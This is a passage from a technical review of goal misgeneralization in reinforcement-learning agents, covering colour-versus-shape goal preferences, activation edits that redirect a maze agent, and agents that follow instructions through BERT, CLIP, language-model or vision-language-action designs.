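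They trace the reversal to how the image encodes colour. A yellow pixel is bright in the red and green channels and dark in the blue one. An agent can therefore detect the yellow line through red, green or both, and training gives it no reason to prefer one. The table shows what each channel contains on a black background.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line |
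| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

Suppose an agent has learned to find the line through the red channel. The green line doesn't appear in that channel, so the agent goes to the gem. An agent that uses the green channel can detect both objects, and the green line looks the same there as its training goal.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralization happens mostly through colour, but the table suggests that shape matters too. The yellow gem is as bright as the green line in the green channel, so an agent that uses this channel and reliably picks the line must be responding to the line's shape or its lack of red. The channel may therefore determine which objects the agent can detect, and shape may then determine which one it picks.

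To check their explanation, they gave agents a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, as one would expect if they used both channels. The agents' preferences between the lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line, which supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have prioritised shape over colour.

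Another result fits less well. They trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, then gave them a choice between a yellow line and a red gem. The red line shows up only in the red channel, where the yellow line looks identical to it, yet about half of the agents pursued the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this. Perhaps some agents had learned to look for red without green, which would help if the walls or the agent's own picture also showed up in the red channel.

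Another 512 agents were trained to reach a white line, and some behaved in ways that none of the others did. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A study with five seeds would have about a 1% chance of including an agent with such a rare behavior, so the averages over five agents in earlier sections are a poor guide to rare failures.

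### What earlier training leaves behind

Seeds and colour channels can decide an agent's goal, but its behaviour in new situations may still follow regularities. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for them by training 298 agents, each with a different training history. Every agent learned to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Most then went through a second stage with a different goal. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, which earned no reward and didn't end the episode.

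Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs. The pairs came from 24 objects with four colours and six shapes, some of which had never appeared in training. Training did not require sensible choices between such objects, so an agent might have wandered about or chosen with no overall pattern across pairs.

To find out, they gave every object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is

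1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

If object A scores 400 points more than object B, the agent should choose A ten times as often as B. The scores can fit well only if the agent's preferences are consistent. No set of scores could match the choices of an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs. In the withheld pairs, not counting near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often 89.7% of the time. This figure measures how consistent each agent's preferences were, not how well they could have been predicted from its training, because the scores come from the agent's own choices in the test.

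On average, shape had more influence than colour, but the influence of individual features varied widely. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. One trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and was influenced only a little by the diamond shape. Black lowers the average for colour because it had the least influence of the colours and shapes used as training goals. It was also the colour of the walls, so agents had a good reason not to approach everything black.

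Preferences from earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still valued blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. It could already find the new goal by its colour, so it had little to gain from learning the shape.

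#### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. The model replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, which determine a value for each colour and shape. An object's value v is the sum of its colour and shape values, and the agent reaches an object that is alone in the maze with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). The model simulates training by raising the goal's value step by step until it reaches a ceiling, which is about 1.43 with the settings that best fit their data.

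How the increase is shared out depends on a table of numbers K, which the model uses for all agents. The entry K(i, j) describes how far training on feature j also changes the value of feature i. If training continues until the goal reaches the ceiling, the value of feature i changes by

(1.43 − v_goal) × kᵢ / (k_colour + k_shape),

where kᵢ is K(i, goal's colour) + K(i, goal's shape), and k_colour and k_shape are the same sum for the goal's own two features. The fitted table gives 8.88 for crosses with themselves, 4.52 for red and 3.50 for diamonds. The entries that link these features are small: −0.41 for red and crosses, 0.35 for red and diamonds, and −0.79 for crosses and diamonds. With all values starting at zero for simplicity, the formula gives the following results.

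| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

The first two rows reproduce the preference for shape after training on red crosses and for colour after training on red diamonds. In the last row, red has become stronger, crosses have gained much less than in the first row, and diamonds have kept nearly all their value. This agent would slightly prefer a red diamond (1.67) to a red cross (1.43), although its latest training rewarded it only for red crosses.

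Psychologists call a similar effect in animal learning *blocking*. An animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone that starts to accompany the light. Brown and Young were partly inspired by a classic model of such learning.

The model predicted which of two objects an agent preferred in 79% of cases, not counting near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 72%, so the earlier stage matters. A version that used both stages but not their order was almost as accurate as the full model, also at 79% after rounding, so order seems to matter much less on average. Brown and Young calculated these percentages on the same agents they used to fit the model. That probably makes little difference, because the model's error was only about 1% higher for training histories withheld from the fitting.

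They trained only one agent for each history, so a difference between two agents could be due to the random seed, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show. The patterns that hold across dozens of histories are more reliable.

### Why colour wins in some tests and shape in others

Agents preferred colour in the "dax" test with balanced training and usually in the mazes with the yellow gem, but they preferred shape in most of Brown and Young's mazes. Convolutional networks can't explain this difference, because the agents in all of these experiments used them. Brown and Young attribute their result to these networks, which earlier studies had found to classify images by shape more than by colour. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* instead traces that earlier finding to ImageNet, the image collection used to train the networks, in which many more categories depend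 on shape than on colour.

How clearly the agent can see the shapes probably matters. In the original mazes with the yellow gem, objects covered at most a few pixels, so there was hardly any shape to learn. Brown and Young drew every object in a 16-by-16-pixel block, always from the same angle. In the "dax" experiment, the objects rotated and the agent approached them from different positions, so a pencil's outline kept changing while its colour stayed about the same. But visibility isn't the whole explanation, because most agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simpler maze still chose the yellow gem over the red line when both were easy to see.

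The particular colours also matter. The test with the red line favoured the gem on colour, because a yellow gem shares both of its bright channels with a yellow line, while a red line shares only one. More agents chose by shape when the line was green and the background was patterned. Brown and Young's results also depend on the features compared, since crosses outweighed red but diamonds did not.

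Earlier training can also change the outcome, as it did for the agents taught 20 shape words and for those that saw red diamonds before red crosses. So reward doesn't consistently attach a goal to colour or to shape. The agent tends to rely on whichever feature its training and vision make easiest to use, and a designer who hasn't tested for this may guess the wrong one.

### Editing the goal inside a trained network

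These studies all infer the goal from the agent's behavior. But in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of one of Langosco and colleagues' agents. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right of the maze. In the test, it could be anywhere in the maze.

Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the agent came to a fork between a path to the cheese and a path to the top-right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71% of them, so it had not simply learned to go to the corner. They could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82% accuracy from three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for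 path length, though the agent could see the whole maze at once. They conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different situations.

Mini and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that represents the cheese. They inspected the 128 feature maps, each 16 by 16 values, about halfway through the network and found 11 that were active where the cheese was. To test whether these maps affect behaviour, they replaced the maps' values with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

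They could also redirect the agent by setting just one of the 32,768 values in these maps to a large positive number. The agent then often walked towards the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 maps worked slightly better than editing one, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

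This is stronger evidence than the gate readings from Chaplot and colleagues' agent, because Mini and colleagues changed the values and observed what the agent did. Even so, the maps may represent only where the cheese is, not a goal of reaching it, since an agent trained to avoid cheese would need the same information. The edits show that later parts of the network often use this location as a destination.

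In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference while the agent was running made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar edit for the top-right corner drew the agent there when added, but didn't keep it away when subtracted. If the network had a separate control for the strength of each goal, both edits should have worked in both directions. Reward had trained this agent to pursue both the cheese and the corner, and these edits could shift the balance between them without replacing one goal with another.

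### What an instruction and varied distractors add

The yellow-line agents had the same goal in every episode and met no other object that they had to avoid. Any feature that distinguished the line from the maze was good enough. Brown and Young's model shows how a distractor changes this. When the maze contains two objects, training pushes the hidden numbers in the direction

(1 − P_goal) × goal's features − P_distractor × distractor's features,

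where P_goal and P_distractor are the probabilities that the agent goes to each object. Suppose the goal is a red cross and the distractor a red diamond. Red appears in both terms, and what remains of it is 1 − P_goal − P_distractor, the probability that the agent reaches neither object. As the agent gets better at finding its way, this falls towards zero, and red stops gaining value directly. Crosses continue to gain as long as the agent sometimes goes to the diamond. Brown and Young found that a version of the model fitted only to agents trained without distractors also predicted the preferences of those trained with them.

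A single fixed distractor still leaves the goal ambiguous. An agent that always has to choose a red cross over a red diamond can ignore colour, so it may go to a blue cross in the test. If the distractors sometimes share the goal's colour and sometimes its shape, as in the worked example with the black sphere, the agent has to use both features.

When the instruction changes between episodes, the red cross can be the target in one and the wrong object in the next, so the agent has to use the instruction to decide which features count. Distractors alone can't make it do this. The instruction also gives the test a correct answer, because an agent told to find "line" should choose the red line over the gem. Nothing in the yellow-line agent's training determines which of the two it should choose.

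Words alone don't remove the ambiguity. The "dax" agent received an instruction, and every training room contained a wrong object, but that object was never black and never a pencil, so no training episode distinguished "black" from "pencil" as the meaning of "dax". An instruction also doesn't help when the scene makes it redundant, because the agent can then identify the goal by sight and ignore the words.

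Even for a single colour word, what the agent learns depends on the distractors. If it has to find "yellow" objects and the distractors are always blue, it can rely on either the red or the green channel, and which one it uses may vary with the random seed. Red distractors rule out relying on the red channel alone, because red and yellow have the same value there, and green distractors likewise rule out the green channel alone. With both in training, the agent has to use the two channels together, since the image encodes yellow as a combination of red and green.

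## Agents whose words were learned apart from the reward

In most of the experiments so far, the agent learned what a word means from the same rewards that taught it to act on the word. Other agents learn about words from labelled answers or large collections of text, and use reward mainly to connect the words to action.

If an agent can act on words it learned apart from the reward, a designer could give it goals it was never rewarded for reaching. An agent that knows what a watermelon is, and has learned from reward to go to whatever a command names, should go to a watermelon the first time someone asks. A test with new words doesn't always show this ability. An agent that was rewarded for fetching a "mug" and is then told to fetch a "cup" is only hearing a new word for a goal it has already been trained on.

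### Words learned by answering questions

In *Interactive Grounded Language Acquisition and Generalization in a 2D World*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2018) train an agent on two tasks in XWORLD, a maze of 7 by 7 squares. A simulated teacher commands the agent to go somewhere and asks it questions on the way, such as what colour the object in the northeast is. The agent learns to navigate from reward, using an actor-critic method, and learns to answer questions from labels, which are the correct one-word answers the teacher supplies during training. The vocabulary includes 119 words for objects, 8 for colours and 9 for spatial relations.

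One test withheld pairs of words from training, much like the black sphere test. "East" and "avocado" might each occur in many commands and questions, but never in the same one. The other test withheld single object words from all commands and questions. The agent encountered "watermelon", for example, only as an answer, so to obey its first command about a watermelon, it had to act on a word that it had learned only to produce.

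The network makes this possible by using the same calculation for both jobs. It describes each square n of the scene by a list of features h(n, d), and each word by a list u(d) of the same length. The score of a word at a square is

score(n) = Σ_d h(n, d) × m(d) × u(d),

where each m(d) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much feature d counts. For a question about colour, the network can learn to turn down the features that only identify the type of object.

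To answer a question, the network finds the square the question is about, scores every word in its vocabulary at that square, and answers with the highest-scoring word. To follow a command, it picks out the important words and scores them at every square, with all features switched on, which produces a map of where the named thing is. If the command is about a place next to an object, the network shifts the map toward that place. The part that chooses actions receives the map and the image, but not the sentence.

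Suppose there were only two features, with apples at (1, 0) and watermelons at (0, 1). Learning to answer "watermelon" pushes that word's numbers towards (0, 1), so that it scores higher than "apple" when the agent looks at a watermelon. When the word first appears in a command, the same numbers give a score of 1 at the watermelon and 0 at the apple. The agent has already learned from other commands to walk to the square with the high score.

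| Withheld from commands and questions | Navigation success | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.5% | 99.7% |
| Half of the word pairs | 84.3% | 97.8% |
| Half of the object words | 85.2% | 97.7% |
| 90% of the object words | 60% | 83% |

The scores in the last three rows are for sentences that contain withheld pairs or words. The two navigation scores of about 85% don't mean that the tests were equally hard, because the average for object words includes simple commands to go to an object, which can't contain a withheld pair. Yu and colleagues also tested two networks that directed attention in other ways, and these did much worse with withheld object words. Their navigation success fell by up to 80% when only one object word in eight was withheld, although they had learned from the same kinds of rewards and labelled answers.

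An agent can therefore use a word correctly in an answer and still be unable to follow a command that contains it. Chaplot, Lee and colleagues later found the same weakness in other models. One of the comparison models uses a recurrent network to compress the whole sentence before the sentence affects what the agent looks at, so an unfamiliar word can have unpredictable effects. That model did handle new words in commands to go between two objects, but only because it had learned to look for any gap between a pair of objects, without recognising either.

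Answering questions also helped the agent learn from reward. When Yu and colleagues trained their own network on navigation alone, it did about as well as one of the other attention networks with some random seeds, and as badly as a network that used plain concatenation with others.

The navigation scores may be slightly inflated. A session ends only when the agent reaches the target or runs out of time, so an agent could visit a wrong object first and still succeed. But the comparison networks scored poorly, which suggests that wandering around was not enough to do well.

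A more important limit is that the designers built the link between answering and navigating into the network, as Oh and colleagues built in the independence of verbs and objects. Labels alone also don't remove ambiguity. If "dax" were only the answer for a black pencil, the labels would leave open the same two meanings as the rewards did. Labels do make the ambiguity easier to fix, because a teacher can ask about any object without waiting for the agent to reach it.

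### Text encoders trained with and without pictures

Researchers can use a *text encoder*, a network that turns a phrase into a list of numbers, that was already trained on large amounts of data instead of teaching an agent words inside the environment. In their third experiment, Lin and colleagues tried two text encoders in their task with five colours and five shapes: BERT, which was trained on text alone, and CLIP, which was trained to match images with their captions. The agent uses only the half of CLIP that handles text. Both encoders were *frozen*, which means that training on reward didn't change them. The table gives the average number of episodes that three agents needed to reach the standard of 9 points.

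| Language input | Trained pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate codes for colour and shape | 67,400 | 94,800 |
| Encoder trained from scratch | 116,200 | 185,900 |
| BERT | 109,000 | not reached in 200,000 |
| CLIP | 56,200 | 72,600 |

With CLIP, the agent needed about a sixth fewer episodes than with separate codes on trained pairs, and about a quarter fewer on held-out ones. It needed less than half as many as with the encoder trained from scratch, which is a more informative comparison because separate codes already mark which word is the colour and which is the shape. CLIP also removed the need for the 168,000 episodes used to pretrain on single words by reward.

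Lin and colleagues suggest that BERT did poorly because its codes aren't connected to anything visual. "Red" and "blue" occur in similar sentences, so a model that learns only from text can give them similar codes. CLIP has to give them different codes, or it would match a picture of a red cube with the caption for a blue one. After 50,000 episodes, CLIP's codes for the 25 phrases were neatly arranged by colour and shape, while BERT's overlapped heavily.

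This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compares only one encoder of each kind, and BERT and CLIP differ in other ways besides whether they learned from pictures. BERT also seems to have slowed learning but not prevented it, since its agents reached an average of 8.5 points on the held-out pairs, not far short of the standard.

#### Five new colour words

Lin and colleagues then tested the CLIP agents on orange, cyan, pink, purple and white, which had not appeared in training as words or as object colours. The agents averaged 6.9 points, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents had adapted to the new colours.

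That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent could earn as much by ignoring the colour word. Like the colour-only agent in the worked example, an agent that goes only by shape is right about 77% of the time with three random distractors. With rewards of 10 and −3, and if a wrong choice ends the episode, it averages

0.77 × 10 − 0.23 × 3 ≈ 7.0

before any penalties for hitting walls, and it does better still if the episode continues. An average of 6.9 does show that the agents were not choosing at random, which would earn about 0.3 if a wrong choice ended the episode. But it doesn't show that they used the new colour words. Rooms in which every distractor has the target's shape would settle the question.

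There is also reason to expect difficulty with new colors, because the agent learned its visual filters from scratch, through rewards for finding red, green, blue, yellow and black objects. It could find an orange cube without practice if CLIP's text encoder places "orange" between "red" and "yellow" and the filters respond to orange objects in a similarly intermediate way. It is less clear why this would work for white. CLIP's own link between words and pictures can't help, because the agent doesn't use CLIP's image encoder. Vision-language-action models do use pretrained vision, but they usually learn from demonstrations.

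### Instructions in people's own words

Text-only pretraining helped much more in a task where different words should lead to the same behaviour. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) trained agents on template instructions in a 3D room and tested them on other wordings. (Felix Hill also led the earlier experiments on viewpoint and negation, but this is a separate study.)

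In the finding task, the room held two objects and the agent had to lift the one named in an instruction such as "Find a flag". There were 80 object names, each with at least 12 different 3D models. The putting task again involved three small objects, a bed and a tray.

Native English speakers supplied synonyms for the nouns in one set of tests, so "mug" might become "cup" and "tray" might become "box". People wrote their own phrases for another set after seeing an object or a pair of objects. Their phrases for the finding task contained 557 different words, compared with 82 in the templates. Some phrases had typing errors, and some named the wrong object because the writer had misidentified it.

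| Language part of the agent | Finding, synonyms | Finding, human wording | Putting, both nouns replaced | Putting, human wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 50% | 50% | 17% | 17% |
| Trained from scratch | 57% | 66% | 10% | 42% |
| Trained from scratch, with typing errors | 64% | 69% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT | 77% | 76% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT with an extra trained layer and typing errors | 74% | 73% | 70% | 70% |
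| Human players | not tested | 75% | not tested | 69% |

Hill and colleagues kept BERT frozen because they expected it would overfit to the templates if adjusted during the long training on reward. The extra layer could still adapt BERT's output to the task. To simulate typing errors, they replaced each character in the training instructions with one from a neighbouring key 1% of the time.

BERT helped most when both nouns were replaced with synonyms, raising the score from 13% to 70% among agents trained with typing errors. Agents trained from scratch had no way to learn that "locomotive" is close in meaning to "train". BERT helped less with human wording in the finding task, where the scores were 69% without it and 73% or 76% with it. People often used the same noun as the template, and sometimes exactly the same phrase, so an agent could follow many of these instructions without knowing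 any synonyms. Training with typing errors also helped a good deal on its own.

The similarity of BERT's codes probably explains both this success and the trouble Lin and colleagues had. If "mug" and "cup" have similar codes, an agent that has learned to respond to one will tend to respond the same way to the other. That helps with synonyms but makes it harder for the agent to treat "red" and "blue" differently. The problem can be overcome, though, since Hill and colleagues' BERT agents followed the original instructions in the finding task 88% to 93% of the time.

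The best agents matched the human players' average score, and Hill and colleagues infer that the agents must have been nearly perfect wherever they had a reasonable chance of success. Equal averages don't show this, because people and agents may have failed on different instructions. The human scores also come from only five players, who sometimes failed because they struggled with the controls or couldn't tell a car from a bus.

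The test goals were all familiar, which is the main limit on using these results to judge whether training with reward can make use of a concept learned elsewhere. The agent had already earned rewards for finding the same kinds of object and putting them in the same places. BERT helped the agent recognise new descriptions of those goals, but the tests didn't require it to pursue a goal it had never been rewarded for.

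### New instructions from familiar words

Xie and colleagues gave their agents CLIP's frozen text encoder, followed by one trainable layer, and withheld about 40% of the instructions in a BabyAI level with four kinds of task. The agents learned only from recorded episodes and their rewards. Two fifths of the recordings came from an expert program, two fifths from an agent trained by imitation, and the rest from random behaviour.

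The DAIL method succeeded on 81.7% of the new instructions, compared with 89.2% of the instructions used in training. When new instructions called for putting one object next to another, it succeeded only 49.1% of the time. It also succeeded on only 57.9% of the trained instructions of this kind, so most of the failures come from the difficulty of the task rather than the new combinations.

The new instructions used familiar words but did not necessarily pair colours with objects in new ways, which is the kind of novelty that matters most here. An agent might first meet "pick up a green box" in the test after learning to go to a green box in training. Xie and colleagues also used the same CLIP encoder in every method they compared, so their results can't show how much CLIP helped. DAIL's advantage over a standard method, which scored 72.6% on new instructions, comes from its other components.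 One predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of only the average, and another matches each instruction with the recorded behaviour it describes.

Xie and colleagues also tested DAIL on ALFRED, a set of simulated household scenes with instructions written by people. DAIL reached the right place in 92.3% of training cases but only 56.8% of validation cases. The validation set varies the scenes as well as the instructions, so the drop could be due to vision or navigation as much as language.

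### A language model as the agent

A language model can also choose the actions itself. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) introduced GLAM, which does this in a text version of BabyAI. At each step, the model receives a prompt with the goal, a written description of what the agent can see, and six possible actions, such as "turn left". The experiments used Flan-T5, a model with 780 million parameters.

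GLAM calculates how likely the model would be to continue the prompt with each action. If an action consists of the word pieces w₁, w₂ and so on, its probability is the product

P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × …

GLAM then rescales the results for the six actions so that they add up to 1, and samples an action using them as probabilities. Some actions are therefore more likely than others before the model has received any reward. PPO, an actor-critic method, then adjusts the model's own weights, whereas BERT and CLIP stayed fixed in the experiments above. This means reward can change how the model represents words as well as how it acts on them.

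Carta and colleagues argue that text alone gives a model an incomplete grasp of words, because predicting the next word doesn't require it to solve problems in an environment or observe the effects of its actions. They cite results from ScienceWorld, a set of text-based science tasks, where language models trained to imitate experts did worse than a much smaller network trained from scratch on reward.

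The GLAM paper presents two kinds of zero-shot test. One keeps the trained tasks but changes the objects, and the other uses new tasks. The paper also compares training on reward with imitation of expert behaviour, to find out what the model gains from trying actions itself.

The tests with new objects can't show whether the model can recognize those objects by sight, because it receives the scene as text. If the goal is "go to the red ball" and the description mentions a red ball two steps ahead, the model can match the two phrases. Matching would also work for an invented name if it appeared in both the goal and the description. New tasks are more revealing, because matching names isn't enough to determine what to do with the object.

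### Descriptions of who is friend and enemy

Language can also tell an agent how its environment works, which may change what it should pursue. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) studied this in MESSENGER, a game on a 10 by 10 grid. The agent has to collect a message from one character and take it to another while avoiding an enemy. A short manual explains each character's role, as in "the ferry chasing you is an enemy". Roles can change between games, so the ferry might be the goal in the next one.

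The agent LED-WM learns a *world model*, a network that predicts how the game will develop and what reward will follow. It learns its policy from the world model's predictions. T5, a frozen language model, turns each sentence of the manual into numbers. The characters appear on the grid as symbols whose codes start out random, so the agent has to learn from playing which symbol stands for the ferry.

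LED-WM connects the manual to the grid by comparing each character's symbol with every sentence. The comparison uses the symbol's learned code and a record of the character's movements relative to the agent. For each step, the record contains a number between −1 and 1, positive if the character is moving away and negative if it is approaching. LED-WM then places information from the best-matching sentences in the character's square, which gives the rest of the network the locations of the goal and the enemy.

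All the tests below included new wording, characters that had never appeared together in training, and characters in roles new to them. Every test but the first also paired characters with new combinations of role and movement.

| Test game | What else was different | LED-WM wins | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three characters that don't move | Nothing | 100% | 88% |
| Three moving characters, usual mix | Nothing | 97% | not reported |
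| Three moving characters, new mix | Mix of movements never used in training | 52% | 95% |
| Five characters | Some share a name and differ only in movement | 35% | 32% |

In the usual mix, one character chases the agent, one flees and one stays still. All the training games with three moving characters had this mix, but a test game could have two or three chasers. The best other method on this test, EMMA, was first trained on easier games. CRL, which had no such training, won 76% of the games.

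Nguyen and Lee think CRL did better than LED-WM because it has a way of countering accidental links in the training data, such as a dog that is always the goal. LED-WM may also have learned a shortcut based on movement. If every training game has exactly one chaser, the agent can match "the ferry chasing you" to the right symbol without knowing which symbol is the ferry, but this fails when there are two chasers. That would explain why LED-WM won every game with still characters, where it had to rely on names.

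More variety in training seems to help. In a related set of games, where training included several mixes of movement, LED-WM scored 1.15 and 1.16 out of a possible 1.5 on two tests that also included new mixes. The best scores for a method that had learned from expert demonstrations were 0.96 and 0.62.

This tests more than wording because the roles are new. An agent that has met the ferry only as an enemy must now treat it as the goal, based on the manual. But the agent learned which symbol is the ferry by playing for reward, so the result resembles success on a held-out colour-shape pair. T5 mainly helps the agent recognise that "won't move" and "stationary" mean the same thing.

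### New goals or new descriptions

The designs differ in where the agent's knowledge of words came from and in whether the test required the agent to pursue a goal it had not been trained on with reward.

| Design | Where the words came from | New in the test | Was the goal new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XWORLD, word pairs | Commands, questions and answers | Pairings of known words | Yes, made from words used in commands |
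| XWORLD, single words | Labelled answers | Object words in commands | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues, new colours | CLIP | Colours and their names | Yes, but the score doesn't show that agents used colour |
| Hill and colleagues, human wording | BERT | Synonyms and human phrasing | No |
| DAIL in BabyAI | CLIP | Whole instructions | Yes, but made from familiar parts |
| GLAM | Flan-T5 | Objects and tasks described in text | Yes for new tasks |
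| LED-WM | T5 for sentences, play for characters | Roles, movements and wording | Yes, but made from familiar parts |

XWORLD's single-word test is the clearest case of reward-trained behaviour using a concept learned elsewhere. The agent learned from labels to recognise a watermelon, and it learned from rewards for other commands to go to whatever a command referred to. The comparison networks show that both kinds of training together aren't enough. The part of the agent that acts also needs access to the concept in a form it can use, and XWORLD's designers provided that access.

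A text-only encoder could not have produced this result on its own. If Hill and colleagues had trained their BERT agent without any harps and then asked it for one, BERT would have encoded "harp" similarly to the names of other instruments, but nothing would have connected that encoding to the sight of a harp. An agent can pursue a visible goal it was never rewarded for only if it has already learned to recognise that goal in some other way.

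## Robot and game agents trained on demonstrations

Most large agents that follow instructions learn by imitation. A person steers a robot or plays a game, and the training data record what the camera showed, what the person did and which instruction applied. Training then makes the recorded actions more likely by minimising the average of

−log π(a | v, l),

where v is the image, l the instruction and a the action. The agent earns nothing for reaching the right object and loses nothing for reaching a wrong one, so these systems can't show how reward attaches a goal to a word. They do show whether words control behaviour in much larger networks, and sometimes with real objects. Two of the systems below, SIMA 2 and RIPT-VLA, also learn from rewards.

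Imitation leaves the same ambiguity as reward, since a policy may be able to reproduce the demonstrated actions without using the words.

### Playing games outside the training set

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows free-form instructions in more than ten 3D environments. These are research simulations and commercial games, such as Goat Simulator 3. SIMA receives the screen image and an instruction, and acts through the keyboard and mouse.

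Commercial games don't report whether a player has carried out an arbitrary instruction, so reward would be hard to supply. Each copy of a game also needs a graphics processor, so the team could not run hundreds at once, as reinforcement learning experiments often do. SIMA therefore learned from recordings of people playing. The team scored it by having people watch videos of its behaviour or by using software to read messages on the screen.

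SIMA uses the same controls in every game, which Abi Raad and colleagues say makes it possible for the agent to play games it never trained on (zero-shot transfer). They call their results promising but preliminary. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind describes a successor built on Gemini, a large pretrained model. The team reports that the new agent substantially narrows the gap with human players across many games, and claims "robust generalization to previously unseen environments".

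Success in a new game is different from success on a held-out combination. If "chop down the tree" is a familiar instruction and the new game only looks different, following it there mainly tests vision and control. Gemini may also have learned about the game from text or images before the agent played it.

SIMA 2 can go on to learn new skills in an unfamiliar environment, with Gemini setting the tasks and providing the rewards. The agent is then learning from reward, but the reward comes from a model already trained on language. If Gemini's rewards for chopping down a tree are wrong, the agent will learn the same error.

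### How much an instruction can add

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are robot policies that start from a network pretrained on images and text. Many add an *action expert*, a smaller network that turns the pretrained network's output into movements. Pretraining should help a VLA recognise a pepper even if no robot demonstration contained one, but the demonstrations may do little to teach it to act on the word "pepper" in an instruction.

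Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, explain the problem with a bound that they take from earlier work. Write H(l | v) for the uncertainty about the instruction once the scene is known. Its unit is the bit, and a choice between two equally likely options is worth 1 bit. The information that the instruction adds about the action, given the scene, is

I(a; l | v) = H(l | v) − H(l | v, a) ≤ H(l | v).

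The subtracted term is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing both the scene and the action. It can't be negative, so the instruction can't add more information than was missing from the scene.

Suppose a drawer appears only in demonstrations of "open the drawer". Seeing the drawer is then enough to identify the instruction, so H(l | v), the entropy of the instruction given the visual observation, is 0 bits. A policy can therefore fit the data perfectly while ignoring the words.

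Now suppose a room always contains a red ball and a blue ball, and each is the target half the time. The scene leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the target. If the demonstrator's path shows which ball was the target, the instruction provides 1 bit of information about the path beyond what the scene provides. A policy that ignores the words can go to the correct ball at best half the time. The two-object rooms in the reward experiments work this way. Even in those rooms, the instruction adds no information about the next step when both balls lie in the same direction.

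Real data sets often fall in between. If 99 demonstrations out of 100 in a scene show the same task, the uncertainty is only 0.08 bits. The bound also implies that the best possible training loss for a policy that ignores the words is at most H(l | v) higher than for one that uses them. Xu and colleagues argue that training therefore tends towards the simpler, vision-only policy.

They also blame the use of a single instruction for the hundreds of images in a demonstration, but this seems less important. The agents in the two-object rooms also received one instruction per episode, and they learned to use it because they couldn't infer it from the room.

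A policy can still use the words when the bound is 0 bits. If the scene and the instruction each determine the action, the network can rely on either one. The same bound applies with the scene and the instruction swapped. If the butter is in the same place whenever the instruction mentions it, looking for it adds almost no information.

### Removing the instruction

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) with the instruction hidden and tested it on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulation of everyday household tasks. It succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy trained with instructions, so a high score on this benchmark is almost no evidence that a robot understands what it is told.

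They repeated the experiment on LIBERO, a simulated tabletop benchmark with four suites of ten tasks. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a complementary test. They took VLAs trained with instructions and removed the instructions only at test time. The VLAs were OpenVLA-OFT, which is open-source, and π0 and π0.5, both from the company Physical Intelligence. The table gives success rates.

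| LIBERO suite | Trained and tested with words | Trained without words | OpenVLA-OFT, words removed | π0.5, words removed | π0, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% | 28.0% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% | 26.8% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% | 15.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.4% |

The first two columns of scores come from Lian and colleagues. In the first three suites, each scene goes with one task, and the policies needed no instruction. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share a scene, so a policy given no instruction has to guess and should succeed about 10% of the time, which is almost exactly what the same policies scored.

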